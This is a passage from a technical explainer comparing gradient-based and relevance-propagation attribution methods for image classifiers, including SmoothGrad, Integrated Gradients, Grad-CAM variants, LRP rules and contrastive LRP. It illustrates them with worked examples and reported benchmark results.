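Only the first factor depends on the class. The second is the effect of pixel $p$ on the deep neurons, so a pixel that strongly affects many of them will tend to have a large gradient for most classes.

The signs of pixel gradients can still differ between classes, but pictures of gradients usually show only magnitudes. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that magnitudes gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They explain that a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. Dropping the sign removes this difference between the two balls, but it also discards some of the difference between classes.

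### Shattered gradients

Input gradients are noisy as well. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added random noise to a picture, too little for a person to notice, and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The classifier labelled every picture along the way correctly, but the gradient fluctuated sharply, so its value at the original picture was a poor guide to its value nearby.

Gradients with respect to the input become noisier as networks get deeper, at least in untrained networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, then computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the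 next.

You can derive the rate of decay by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over the paths whose neurons are all active. Assume that each input activates half the neurons in every layer, and that any two inputs have a quarter of the neurons active in common. Over $L$ layers, one input then activates a fraction $1/2^L$ of the paths, and two inputs have $1/4^L$ in common. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so only the common ones contribute to the correlation between the two gradients:

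$$\frac{1/4^L}{1/2^L}=\frac1{2^L}.$$

After ten layers this is about 0.001.

Residual networks (ResNets) have skip connections, which carry activations past some layers unchanged. With batch normalisation, the usual rescaling of activations, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt L$. For a ResNet of 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 if what each layer adds is multiplied by 0.1, and 0.1 without that scaling. They saw the same contrast between plain and residual convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

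This analysis applies at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It also concerns the correlation between gradients for different inputs, not between neighbouring pixels in one map. The result therefore makes noisy maps in deep networks plausible but does not measure them. The fluctuating pixel is more direct evidence because it comes from a working classifier, but it is only one example.

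### Grad-CAM at three depths

Gur and colleagues measured the effect of depth by applying Grad-CAM to a trained VGG-19 at the usual layer, then 4 and 8 layers shallower. They also ran segmentation tests on PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with 20 object classes, using a classifier trained for it. Higher is better for all the numbers below.

| Measure | Usual layer | 4 layers shallower | 8 layers shallower |
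|---|---|---|---|
| Negative perturbation AUC, predicted class | 37.8 | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| Negative perturbation AUC, target class | 39.4 | 30.9 | 16.5 |
| ImageNet pixel accuracy | 66.5 | 65.5 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet mAP | 62.4 | 61.6 | 51.1 |
| VOC pixel accuracy | 52.6 | 18.4 | 17.2 |
| VOC mAP | 41.7 | 44.5 | 43.4 |

The perturbation score falls immediately, while ImageNet segmentation hardly changes over the first four layers and then drops. On VOC, pixel accuracy falls sharply but mAP rises slightly. The shallower maps may still rank pixels reasonably well, while the cutoff used to compute pixel accuracy marks far too much or too little of the image.

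The advantage of explaining the target class rather than the predicted one shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.5. This is only weak evidence that class-specificity fades, because the scores themselves shrink too. These tests also don't distinguish between the possible causes, since channels that respond to edges, gradients that cancel and noisy gradients would all lower the scores.

### Repairs that stay with gradients

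If the gradient at one exact image is noisy, an obvious remedy is to average it over similar images. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting gradient maps:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}\nabla S_c(x+\epsilon_m),\qquad \epsilon_m\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps with a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye. On 200 random images, SmoothGrad was consistently more coherent than the plain gradient, and on images with two objects it seemed to separate the classes better. However, SmoothGrad also introduces some noise into the maps. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise added to the input pushes some pixels outside their valid range, where the gradient has no clear meaning.

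Integrated Gradients deals with a different problem, saturation. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Take the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives the input no credit for an output of 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input:

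$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole output. In general, the values add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is the same along the line from the origin to the input, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input. In a ReLU network with biases, any difference between the two comes from the biases.

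Averaging along the line can also mix in gradients unrelated to the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give the example of a function equal to $x_1+3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $(10,6)$ at the point $(4,4)$ but $(2.5,3.5)$ at $(1.5,1.5)$. It ranks $x_1$ higher at the first point and $x_2$ higher at the second, although the function is $3x_1+x_2$ at both. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued for the method by claiming that it alone satisfies a set of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to this uniqueness claim, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms.

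Srinivas and Fleuret proved that the conflict in their example is general. No map over the inputs alone can always account for the whole output and also depend only on the linear function that applies at the input. A linear function of $D$ inputs has $D+1$ parameters, because of its bias, and a map has only $D$ values. Their solution is to give the biases attributions of their own. For a ReLU network,

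$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\sum_m b_m\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_m},$$

where the second sum runs over every bias in the network. In the saturated example, the whole output goes to the constant 1 at the front of the formula.

The bias of a convolutional channel acts at every position, so its terms form a grid that you can display as an image. To make a map, FullGrad takes the magnitude of each grid, rescales it to between 0 and 1, enlarges it, and adds up the grids from all layers together with gradient × input. After the rescaling, the total no longer equals the logit. Taking magnitudes also counts evidence against a class as evidence for it, which may be one reason Gur and colleagues found that FullGrad gave similar maps for both objects in a picture.

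In the negative perturbation test for the predicted class, Integrated Gradients scored 10.4, SmoothGrad 12.0 and FullGrad 32.1, all below Grad-CAM's 37.8. Switching to the target class raised the scores of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad by only 0.1 each, and FullGrad's by 0.3. Averaging gradients at the pixels evidently does not recover what a deep layer provides. FullGrad, the only one of the three that includes terms from deep layers, does much better than the other two.

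LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, returns to the channel grids but drops the spatial average. It multiplies each activation by the positive part of the gradient at its own position:

$$L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

For the edge channel with activations of 3 and gradients of 2 and −2, LayerCAM gives 6 on the ear and 0 on the fence, whereas Grad-CAM gave zero for both. LayerCAM can therefore produce useful maps at shallower layers, which it then merges with those from deeper layers. But *Feature Activation Map* (Liao, Gao and Zhang, 2023) notes that LayerCAM still relies on the same derivatives as Grad-CAM. If the gradient at a position is noisy, the map will be noisy there too.

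Recent work still faces a tension between depth and detail. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the maps from a shallow layer and all selected layers above it, so that a pixel stays bright only if every map marks it. It scores maps from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines a perturbation test with checks on how compact and stable the map is. At the shallowest stage of ResNet-18, multiplying raised the score of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, from 0.37 to 0.51. LayerCAM, which weights each position separately, started at 0.52 and rose only to 0.55, so its weights had already achieved most of the improvement. Integrated Gradients scored 0.33. On Swin-Tiny, a transformer, multiplying lowered the scores of both Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM. Scores varied a lot between images, with standard deviations around 0.3.

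### Multiplying a coarse map by a fine one

Selvaraju and colleagues had already combined two maps in a simpler way. Guided backpropagation alters the gradient by passing back only positive values, and only through active neurons. It produces sharp pictures that are nearly identical for different classes. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog beside it.

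Forty-three online workers saw maps made from photographs containing two kinds of object and were asked which kind each map depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. That is a clear improvement, though 61% is not impressive for a choice between two objects.

They also masked patches of 2,510 images and compared the maps with the resulting changes in the network's score. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. By this measure, nearly all of Guided Grad-CAM's agreement with the network came from the coarse Grad-CAM map. Masking whole patches is also a coarse test, so it might miss a benefit from fine detail.

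Replacing guided backpropagation with a finished LRP map leaves the same limitation if the LRP map uses the z+ rule. That map hardly changes with the class, so the separation has to come from Grad-CAM, at the resolution of its grid. Where a cat and a dog meet inside one 16-by-16 block, the product of the two maps will show the edges of both. Multiplying by the Grad-CAM map also changes the total relevance, so conservation is lost.

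### Weighting channels by relevance

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum of channels but replace the gradients. They propagate relevance down to the chosen layer with the z+ rule and add up each channel's relevance over all positions:

$$\alpha_k^c=\sum_{i,j}R^{c}_{k,ij},\qquad L^c=\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k .$$

The z+ rule alone would give similar weights for every class, so Relevance-CAM uses a contrastive starting point from an earlier version of LRP. The target class starts with its logit as relevance, and the other classes share a negative total of the same size. Relevance-CAM uses no gradients, so strictly speaking it replaces them with relevance rather than combining the two.

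Lee and colleagues plotted the channel weights in a ResNet-50 for a picture of a tench, a kind of fish. At layer 4, the deepest of its four groups of layers, a few channels stood out with either method. At layer 3, the gradient weights had become noisy and flat, while the relevance weights still singled out a few channels. They then took 2,000 images that the network classified correctly and measured the overlap (IoU) between the map and a box around the object:

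| Layer of ResNet-50 | Overlap with Grad-CAM | Overlap with Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shallowest) | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 4 (deepest) | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM tie at the deepest layer, and almost all of Relevance-CAM's advantage is at shallower layers. A second test kept only the half of the pixels ranked highest in each map and measured the average percentage drop in the class's probability, where lower is better. At layer 2 of ResNet-50, the drop was 74.91% for Grad-CAM and 39.02% for Relevance-CAM. At an intermediate layer of VGG-16, the drops were 85.43% and 72.25%, a much smaller improvement. Domeniconi and colleagues found the average drop to be the least reliable of the measures they compared, partly because a map that highlights everything scores perfectly. This test avoids that problem by keeping exactly half the pixels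 for every map.

Relevance-CAM still gives each channel a single weight, so it cannot separate the ear from the fence if one channel responds to both. It can work at a shallow layer only if some channels there respond mainly to the target object. Lee and colleagues therefore take its success as evidence that even shallow layers of ResNet-50 contain class-specific information, and they conclude that VGG-16 has less of it at intermediate layers. In their clearest example, the maps separate a zebra from an elephant in the same picture even at layer 1, but a zebra's stripes are easy to pick out for channels that detect simple patterns. In a picture of a magpie, the layer 1 map also highlights the bar the bird is sitting on.

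Much of the benefit may come from the contrastive relevance itself, not from using it to weight channels. In a supplement, Lee and colleagues tested this at an intermediate layer of ResNet-152. With the maps cut off at a 25% threshold, the overlap was 0.28 for Grad-CAM, 0.39 for contrastive LRP alone and 0.42 for Relevance-CAM. On GoogLeNet, the figures were 0.26, 0.37 and 0.38. At a 75% threshold on GoogLeNet, however, Grad-CAM and contrastive LRP both scored 0.47, while Relevance-CAM reached 0.51.

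## Why does relevance propagation give detailed maps that barely depend on the class?

Relevance-CAM needs a contrastive starting point because the z+ rule alone gives nearly the same relevance for every class. Both this weakness and the fine detail of z+ maps arise because the rule divides relevance in proportion to the positive contributions in the forward pass, which are the same for every class below the top layer.

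### Where the detail comes from

Grad-CAM stops at a deep layer and enlarges a coarse grid, while relevance propagation continues down through every filter to single pixels. At each step, a neuron's share of the relevance depends on its activation as well as its weight, so inactive neurons get nothing and strongly active ones tend to get the most. In shallow layers, edges and textures activate many neurons strongly, while a clear sky activates few. The map therefore traces outlines, fur and stripes.

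Pooling layers, which shrink the grids, also affect how sharp the maps are. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small block, so relevance usually goes back to that one neuron, while average pooling spreads relevance over the whole block. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) got sharper maps from VGG-16, which has only max pooling, than from GoogLeNet, and they attribute the difference to the few average pooling layers in GoogLeNet.

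Gradient × input also reaches the pixels, but its maps are noisy in deep networks. In the earlier example, its equivalent, LRP-0, turned a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99, where the z+ rule would pass down 1 and 0. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) calculates how large such effects can get. With a starting relevance of 1, the z+ rule keeps the total between 0 and 1 at every depth, however large the weights are. For the alpha-beta rule with $\beta=1$, the paper's upper limit on the total positive relevance after ten layers is above 500,000. For gradients, the limit grows with the size of the weights. Real maps stay far below these limits, but the limits show how much noise a positive-only rule excludes. The paper also suggests that this is why LRP maps change little when experimenters replace a network's learned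 weights with random ones.

### The cost in the small network

The z+ rule gave class A a map of $(7,2)$. For class B, it assigns the whole logit of 3 to $h_1$, which passes 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, so the map is $(2,1)$. The input $x_1$ scores higher than $x_2$ for both classes. With gradient × input, the maps were $(8,1)$ and $(0,3)$, so $x_1$ scored higher for class A and $x_2$ for class B.

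The z+ rule can't produce this switch. It sends two thirds of the relevance of $h_1$ to $x_1$, and all the relevance of $h_2$. If the hidden neurons have relevances $r_1$ and $r_2$, neither of them negative, then the share of $x_1$ is

$$\frac{\tfrac23r_1+r_2}{r_1+r_2}\ \ge\ \tfrac23 .$$

If you added more classes on top of these two hidden neurons, $x_1$ would still get at least two thirds of the relevance for each one, whatever the output weights. LRP-0 avoids this limit because it gives the hidden neurons relevances of $(6,-3)$ for class B, and the negative relevance of $h_2$ subtracts from the relevance of $x_1$.

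More layers make the problem worse. In this network, the top and bottom layers happen to divide relevance in the same proportions: the first neuron gets two thirds for A and everything for B, and the second gets the rest. If further layers below did the same, the first neuron in each layer would have the following share, where the second row is the actual network.

| Layers passed | Share for class A | Share for class B | Gap |
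|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.667 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.741 | 0.778 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.004 |

Each layer divides the gap by three, and both classes approach a split of three quarters to one quarter.

### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this in *When Explanations Lie*. You can write the shares in each layer $l$ as a matrix $Z_l$, with one column for every neuron of the layer above. If $r$ is the starting relevance, which equals the logit for the chosen class and zero for the others, the map for a network of $L$ layers is

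$$R^{(\text{input})}=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_L\,r,\qquad (Z_l)_{ij}=\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}.$$

The matrices come from the forward pass, so the choice of class affects only $r$. Suppose the product of the matrices has rank 1, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. Each column also sums to 1, because the z+ rule conserves relevance. The columns are therefore all the same vector $c$, and the map is the logit times $c$. The class can change the brightness of the whole map, or flip its sign if the logit is negative, but not its pattern. Rescaling the map for display also removes the difference in brightness.

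The product approaches rank 1 when its columns converge to a single direction. The columns of the first matrix have no negative entries, so they all point into the same corner of the space and together span a cone. Each column of the product $Z_1Z_2$ is a mixture of these columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside that cone. The widest angle between columns can therefore never grow as more matrices are added. Sixt and colleagues showed that for an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit, this angle shrinks to zero, unless the limiting matrix has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles.

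A real network has a finite number of layers, and the theorem doesn't establish how close it gets to convergence. Sixt and colleagues simulated the process with random non-negative matrices matching the layer sizes of VGG-16. The columns converged exponentially fast and were identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers because neurons with separate input patches have columns at right angles to each other. The columns for neurons at the same position converge on a common pattern first, and those for different positions mix only as overlapping filters connect them.

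The gradient is also a product of matrices, but these contain weights of both signs, so nothing confines the columns to a shrinking cone.

Ignoring negative contributions also makes the pattern $c$ depend on the network's weights and connections, not just the function it computes. Suppose we add two neurons to the small network that both copy $x_2$, and connect them to class B with weights of 10 and −10. Their contributions always cancel, so every logit stays the same. But the z+ rule counts only the neuron with the positive weight. It splits B's relevance between $h_1$ and that neuron in the ratio 6 to 10, which changes the map from $(2,1)$ to $(0.75,2.25)$. LRP-0 still gives $(0,3)$. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG-19, using an equivalent network in which the z+ rule moves nearly all the relevance to image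 regions that have no connection to the output.

### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested a wide range of methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet validation images. To measure how similar two maps were, they mostly used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical.

The first test compared the map for the true class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the z+ rule and similar methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods, including those based on gradients. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same. The L1 norm of their difference was 0.000371 after both maps were rescaled to between 0 and 1.

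The second test, introduced by Julius Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, replaces the learned weights with random values, from the output down. The predictions become meaningless, so a map that explains them ought to change. The z+ maps stayed almost the same even after randomization reached the convolutional layers. Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped a map's sign, as expected if only the multiple of $c$ can change. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared each map with its inverse and kept the higher score.

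A third test measured convergence directly by replacing the relevance at a deep layer with two sets of random numbers, propagating both down, and calculating the cosine similarity between the results at each layer. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. With five random vectors per image, almost every modified rule reached at least 0.99. In a network of only six layers trained on CIFAR-10, the median for the z+ rule was above 0.999999.

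The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ also converged, although it passes on some negative relevance. With $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$, convergence was weaker on VGG-16, but the maps were noisier. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences between activations for the actual input and a reference input, did not converge. Its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence that separating the signs causes the problem.

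### Do gradient maps depend on the class?

These results seem to contradict the case for hybrid methods. Gur and colleagues state that gradient methods are class-specific at deep layers but not at the input, whereas Sixt and colleagues found that gradient maps at the input do change with the class.

Earlier evidence supports Gur and colleagues. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran an image through the classifier AlexNet and computed gradient maps for the most active neuron in a layer, another neuron chosen at random, and a random mixture of all the layer's neurons. The maps hardly differed, especially when they started from a deep layer. They highlighted whatever recognisable object was in the foreground, even when the chosen neuron was for another class. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues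 (2019) saw the same thing on VGG-16, where gradient × input put its scores in the same areas of a picture of a cat and a dog for both classes.

Both findings can be true because they concern different features of the map. Gradients at the pixels are noisy, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" can have different speckles over the same part of the picture. These differences lower the SSIM, but a person sees the same bright area in both maps. The gradient retains information about the class, as the small network shows, but in a deep network that information is hard to see at the pixels. The z+ rule loses it while propagating relevance back to the pixels, so its maps look alike and are almost the same numerically.

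### Masks and pooling switches

Gu and colleagues offered a different explanation two years before Sixt and colleagues. They computed z+ maps on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet for each image's three most probable classes and for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. All the maps for an image were almost identical. They ruled out the first-order approximation in deep Taylor decomposition as the cause by proving that including the higher-order terms leads to the same rules.

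They attributed this to the ReLU masks, which record which neurons were active, and the pooling switches, which record which neuron had the largest activation in each block. Relevance can reach only the neurons marked in these records, and for a given image the records are the same whichever class is being explained. Mahendran and Vedaldi had proposed the same cause for gradient maps.

Sixt and colleagues reject this account of the z+ rule, and the small network suggests that they are right. It has no pooling, and both hidden neurons are active at $(2,1)$, so the masks exclude nothing. The z+ maps for A and B still rank the inputs in the same order, while gradient × input, which uses the same masks, separates the two classes. Masks also determine only which pixels can get a score, not how large the score is. But masks may well explain why gradient maps for different classes cover the same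 object, since the rank-1 argument doesn't apply to gradients.

### What randomizing the weights can show

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, dispute the second of the three tests. Several of them helped develop LRP. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred patches and tracked the fall in the network's output. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. But the gradient methods do better than guided backpropagation and LRP on the weight-randomization test.

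They first object that noise improves a map's score on the randomization test, where a lower SSIM is better. SSIM includes a term for the covariance between two patches, and they prove that the expected SSIM is lowest when this covariance is zero. A map of random numbers, generated afresh each time, would therefore pass with one of the best possible scores. The noise in gradient maps improves their scores in the same way.

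The other objections concern how much randomization changes what the network computes. If the layers below the random ones don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above can make the grass affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomization. In ResNets, skip connections also bypass the randomized layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so it was correct for the LRP map to stay nearly the same.

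Strong activations also tend to dominate the input to later neurons. Suppose a neuron receives input through random weights from two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations at least ten times larger than the other. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the formula that Binder and colleagues derive gives the weaker group at most a 3% chance of contributing more. The regions that activated the network strongly therefore usually remain important after randomization.

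Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can detect whether the weights have any effect on a map, but can't rank the methods that pass. This limit is fair, and it removes one reason for thinking that gradient maps are more faithful. It does less to defend the z+ rule, because the random-class test leaves the network unchanged and noise can't explain an SSIM close to 1. The cosine test uses neither SSIM nor random weights. A strongly active region may contribute to many classes, but it can count for one and against another, as $h_2$ does for A and B, and the z+ map doesn't show this.

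### Subtracting the other classes

If the maps for all classes share one dominant pattern, you can subtract it. Contrastive LRP, the repair that Gu and colleagues propose, computes a second map for everything except the target class and keeps only what is left over:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}}=\max(0,\ R_{\text{target}}-R_{\text{rest}}).$$

In the first version of contrastive LRP, the second map starts with the same total relevance as the first, divided equally among the other classes. For class A of the small network, the target map is $(7,2)$. B is the only other class, so the second map starts with all 9 units at B and ends as $(6,3)$. The difference is $(1,-1)$, and setting negative entries to zero leaves $(1,0)$. For class B, the difference between $(2,1)$ and $(\tfrac73,\tfrac23)$ leaves $(0,\tfrac13)$. The first input now has the most relevance for A, and the second has the most for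 B. However, the map for A keeps only 1 of its 9 units, so contrastive LRP does not conserve relevance.

The second version reverses the sign of the target's weights in the top layer, so the second map shows the evidence against the class. For B, all 3 units then go through $h_2$ to $x_1$, and $(2,1)$ minus $(3,0)$ leaves $(0,1)$. The idea comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), whose method also uses the z+ rule. That method subtracts just below the top layer and propagates the difference down.

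On VGG-16, both contrastive versions could separate zebras from elephants, even in a picture with a herd of each. Gu and colleagues also ran a pointing game on 50,000 ImageNet images, which checks whether the brightest part of a map lies inside a box around the object. Contrastive LRP was consistently much more accurate than ordinary LRP. In another test, they covered the 9-by-9 patch around each map's highest point and measured the drop in the true class's activation. On AlexNet, the average drop was 0.162 for LRP and 0.209 for the first contrastive version. On VGG-16, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.371 to 0.384, and guided backpropagation produced a larger drop than either, 0.448. Because guided backpropagation is class-insensitive, this test isn't a good measure of class-specificity. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes still look alike.

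Sixt and colleagues argue that the subtraction doesn't stop the two maps from converging, and that contrastive LRP displays the small difference that remains. In the five-layer example above, that difference would be 0.4% of the relevance. Rescaling makes it visible, but each additional layer shrinks it further, and subtraction can't recover it once it falls below the computer's rounding error. The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop does make maps more class-specific on existing networks, but Sixt and colleagues argue that adding more fully connected layers would make the maps class-insensitive again.

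### Setting the starting relevance with a gradient

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the first version of contrastive LRP gives each of the 999 non-target classes about 0.1% of the penalty. When it maps the cat in a picture of a cat and a dog, it penalizes "dog" no more than "submarine". *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) also shows that equal penalties can make the map highlight the wrong input. In a small example, the penalties from two other classes cancel all the relevance of a neuron that strongly supports the target class.

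Their method, softmax-gradient LRP, sets the starting relevance of each class $n$ to the gradient of the target's probability $p_t$ with respect to that class's logit $S_n$:

$$r_n=\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial S_n}=\begin{cases}p_t(1-p_t)&\text{if } n=t,\\-p_t\,p_n&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The z+ rule then propagates these values down, with the bounded-pixel rule at the input, and the final map keeps only positive scores. The starting values add up to zero, as in contrastive LRP, but each other class now gets a penalty proportional to its probability. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, "cat" 0.39 and the remaining classes 0.01 in total, "dog" gets over 98% of the penalty in a map for "cat".

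This method is only minimally hybrid, since it uses the gradient just for the step from the probability to the logits. It also reverses the usual advice to start from the logit, because a contrastive map is meant to count evidence against the dog as evidence for the cat. Starting from the softmax output also works with ordinary gradients. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes this as a way to get a weighted contrast between classes. It adds that such a method will obviously do better than one based on the logit if the test measures the target's probability.

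In Iwana and colleagues' examples, softmax-gradient LRP removes a spider almost completely from the map for "spider web". They found that it isolated objects more cleanly than contrastive LRP, particularly for birds, since ImageNet has about 60 kinds of bird that share the same features. The method did badly when the target filled the whole image or was a minor part of the scene, such as the chocolate sauce on a plate of food. In the second case, the penalties from the more prominent objects overwhelmed the target.

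Softmax-gradient LRP changes only $r$. The matrices below it are still those of the z+ rule, so the convergence argument applies to it as it does to contrastive LRP.

### Different rules for different layers

The third repair changes some of the matrices. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a set of rules that LRP users had gradually settled on:

- In the fully connected layers near the output, use LRP-0 or the epsilon rule, which pass on negative relevance.
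- In the convolutional layers, use the alpha-beta rule, with $\alpha$ equal to 1 (the z+ rule) or 2.
- In the first layer, or the first few, use the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs, or the bounded-pixel rule.

For class B of the small network, LRP-0 in the top layer gives the hidden neurons relevances of $(6,-3)$. The z+ rule in the bottom layer then passes 4 from $h_1$ to $x_1$, 2 from $h_1$ to $x_2$, and −3 from $h_2$ to $x_1$. The resulting map is $(1,2)$, so $x_2$ now has the higher relevance. The map for class A is still $(7,2)$. Signed relevance in a single layer is enough to separate the classes here, and the relevance still adds up to the logit.

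Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured what share of the positive relevance falls inside a box around the object, then multiplied that share by the image's area divided by the box's area, which gives small objects more weight. A uniform map scores 1, and higher scores are better. They used CaffeNet on PASCAL VOC 2007, where many images contain several kinds of object, and VGG-16 on ImageNet, where each image has one label.

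| Rules | CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| z+ in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Mixed, with z+ in the convolutional layers | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Mixed, with $\alpha=2$ and the flat rule in the first layer | 2.72 | 1.90 |

Mixing rules helps most on PASCAL VOC, where a map that highlights every object scores lower. On ImageNet, the mixed rules with z+ improve only slightly on z+ alone, and the gain disappears without the weighting for size (69.9% of the relevance is inside the box with z+ everywhere, and 69.0% with the mixed rules). LRP-0 scores higher than z+ on CaffeNet but lower on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its poor result on VGG-16 to gradient shattering, since VGG-16 is the deeper network. This fits the idea that noise hides the class information in gradients as depth increases.

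*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) calls the combination of epsilon, z+ and flat rules an established best practice, and Sarpong and Commey write that combining rules is empirically more faithful to the model than using any single rule. The box scores above support a narrower claim, because they measure whether relevance lands on the object, not whether the network used those pixels.

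Sixt and colleagues also tested mixed rules. Randomizing the weights of VGG-16 did change the maps, but mostly by making whole regions brighter or darker. This happened because the relevance vectors, compared by cosine similarity, stayed distinct through the three fully connected layers and began to converge where the alpha-beta rule took over. The class can thus determine how much relevance each region gets, while the pattern of edges inside a region stays the same. The result is close to a Grad-CAM map multiplied by a class-insensitive fine map. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that using the flat rule throughout the convolutional layers gives maps that look very similar to those from class activation mapping.

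ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, preceded by a layer that averages each channel over all positions. The backward pass therefore gives every position in the last convolutional layer the same starting signal. The grid there is only 7 by 7, so a few 3-by-3 filters can connect most of it. On ResNet-50, Sixt and colleagues found that the mixed rules did not stop the map as a whole from converging.

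## How does attribution-guided factorization combine both signals at every convolutional layer?

Contrastive LRP, softmax-gradient LRP and the mixed rules all add class information to the backward pass near the output, and each later step of the z+ rule can only weaken it. Attribution-guided factorization (AGF), the hybrid method that Gur and colleagues propose, adds class information again at every convolutional layer by computing gradients alongside the relevance and merging the two before passing the result to the next layer down.

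At each convolutional layer, AGF takes these steps:

1. Pass the relevance down in proportion to the size of each contribution. This gives the main relevance term, $C$.
2. Pass the same relevance down a second time, ignoring the activations. This gives the input-independent term, $A$.
3. Use the sign of $C$ to divide the positions in the grid into foreground and background. Then score how closely the activations at each position match the foreground ($F_a$), and do the same for the gradients ($F_g$).
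4. Multiply the activations by the gradients, which gives $M$.
5. Combine $A$, $F_a$, $F_g$ and $M$ into a residual, add it to $C$, and subtract a constant so that the total relevance stays the same.

The result is the incoming relevance for the next layer down. In fully connected layers, AGF uses only $C$, except in the lowest one, where it adds $M$ as the residual. AGF has no settings to tune because it repeatedly rescales its terms instead of weighting them.

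### A starting point that favours the target class

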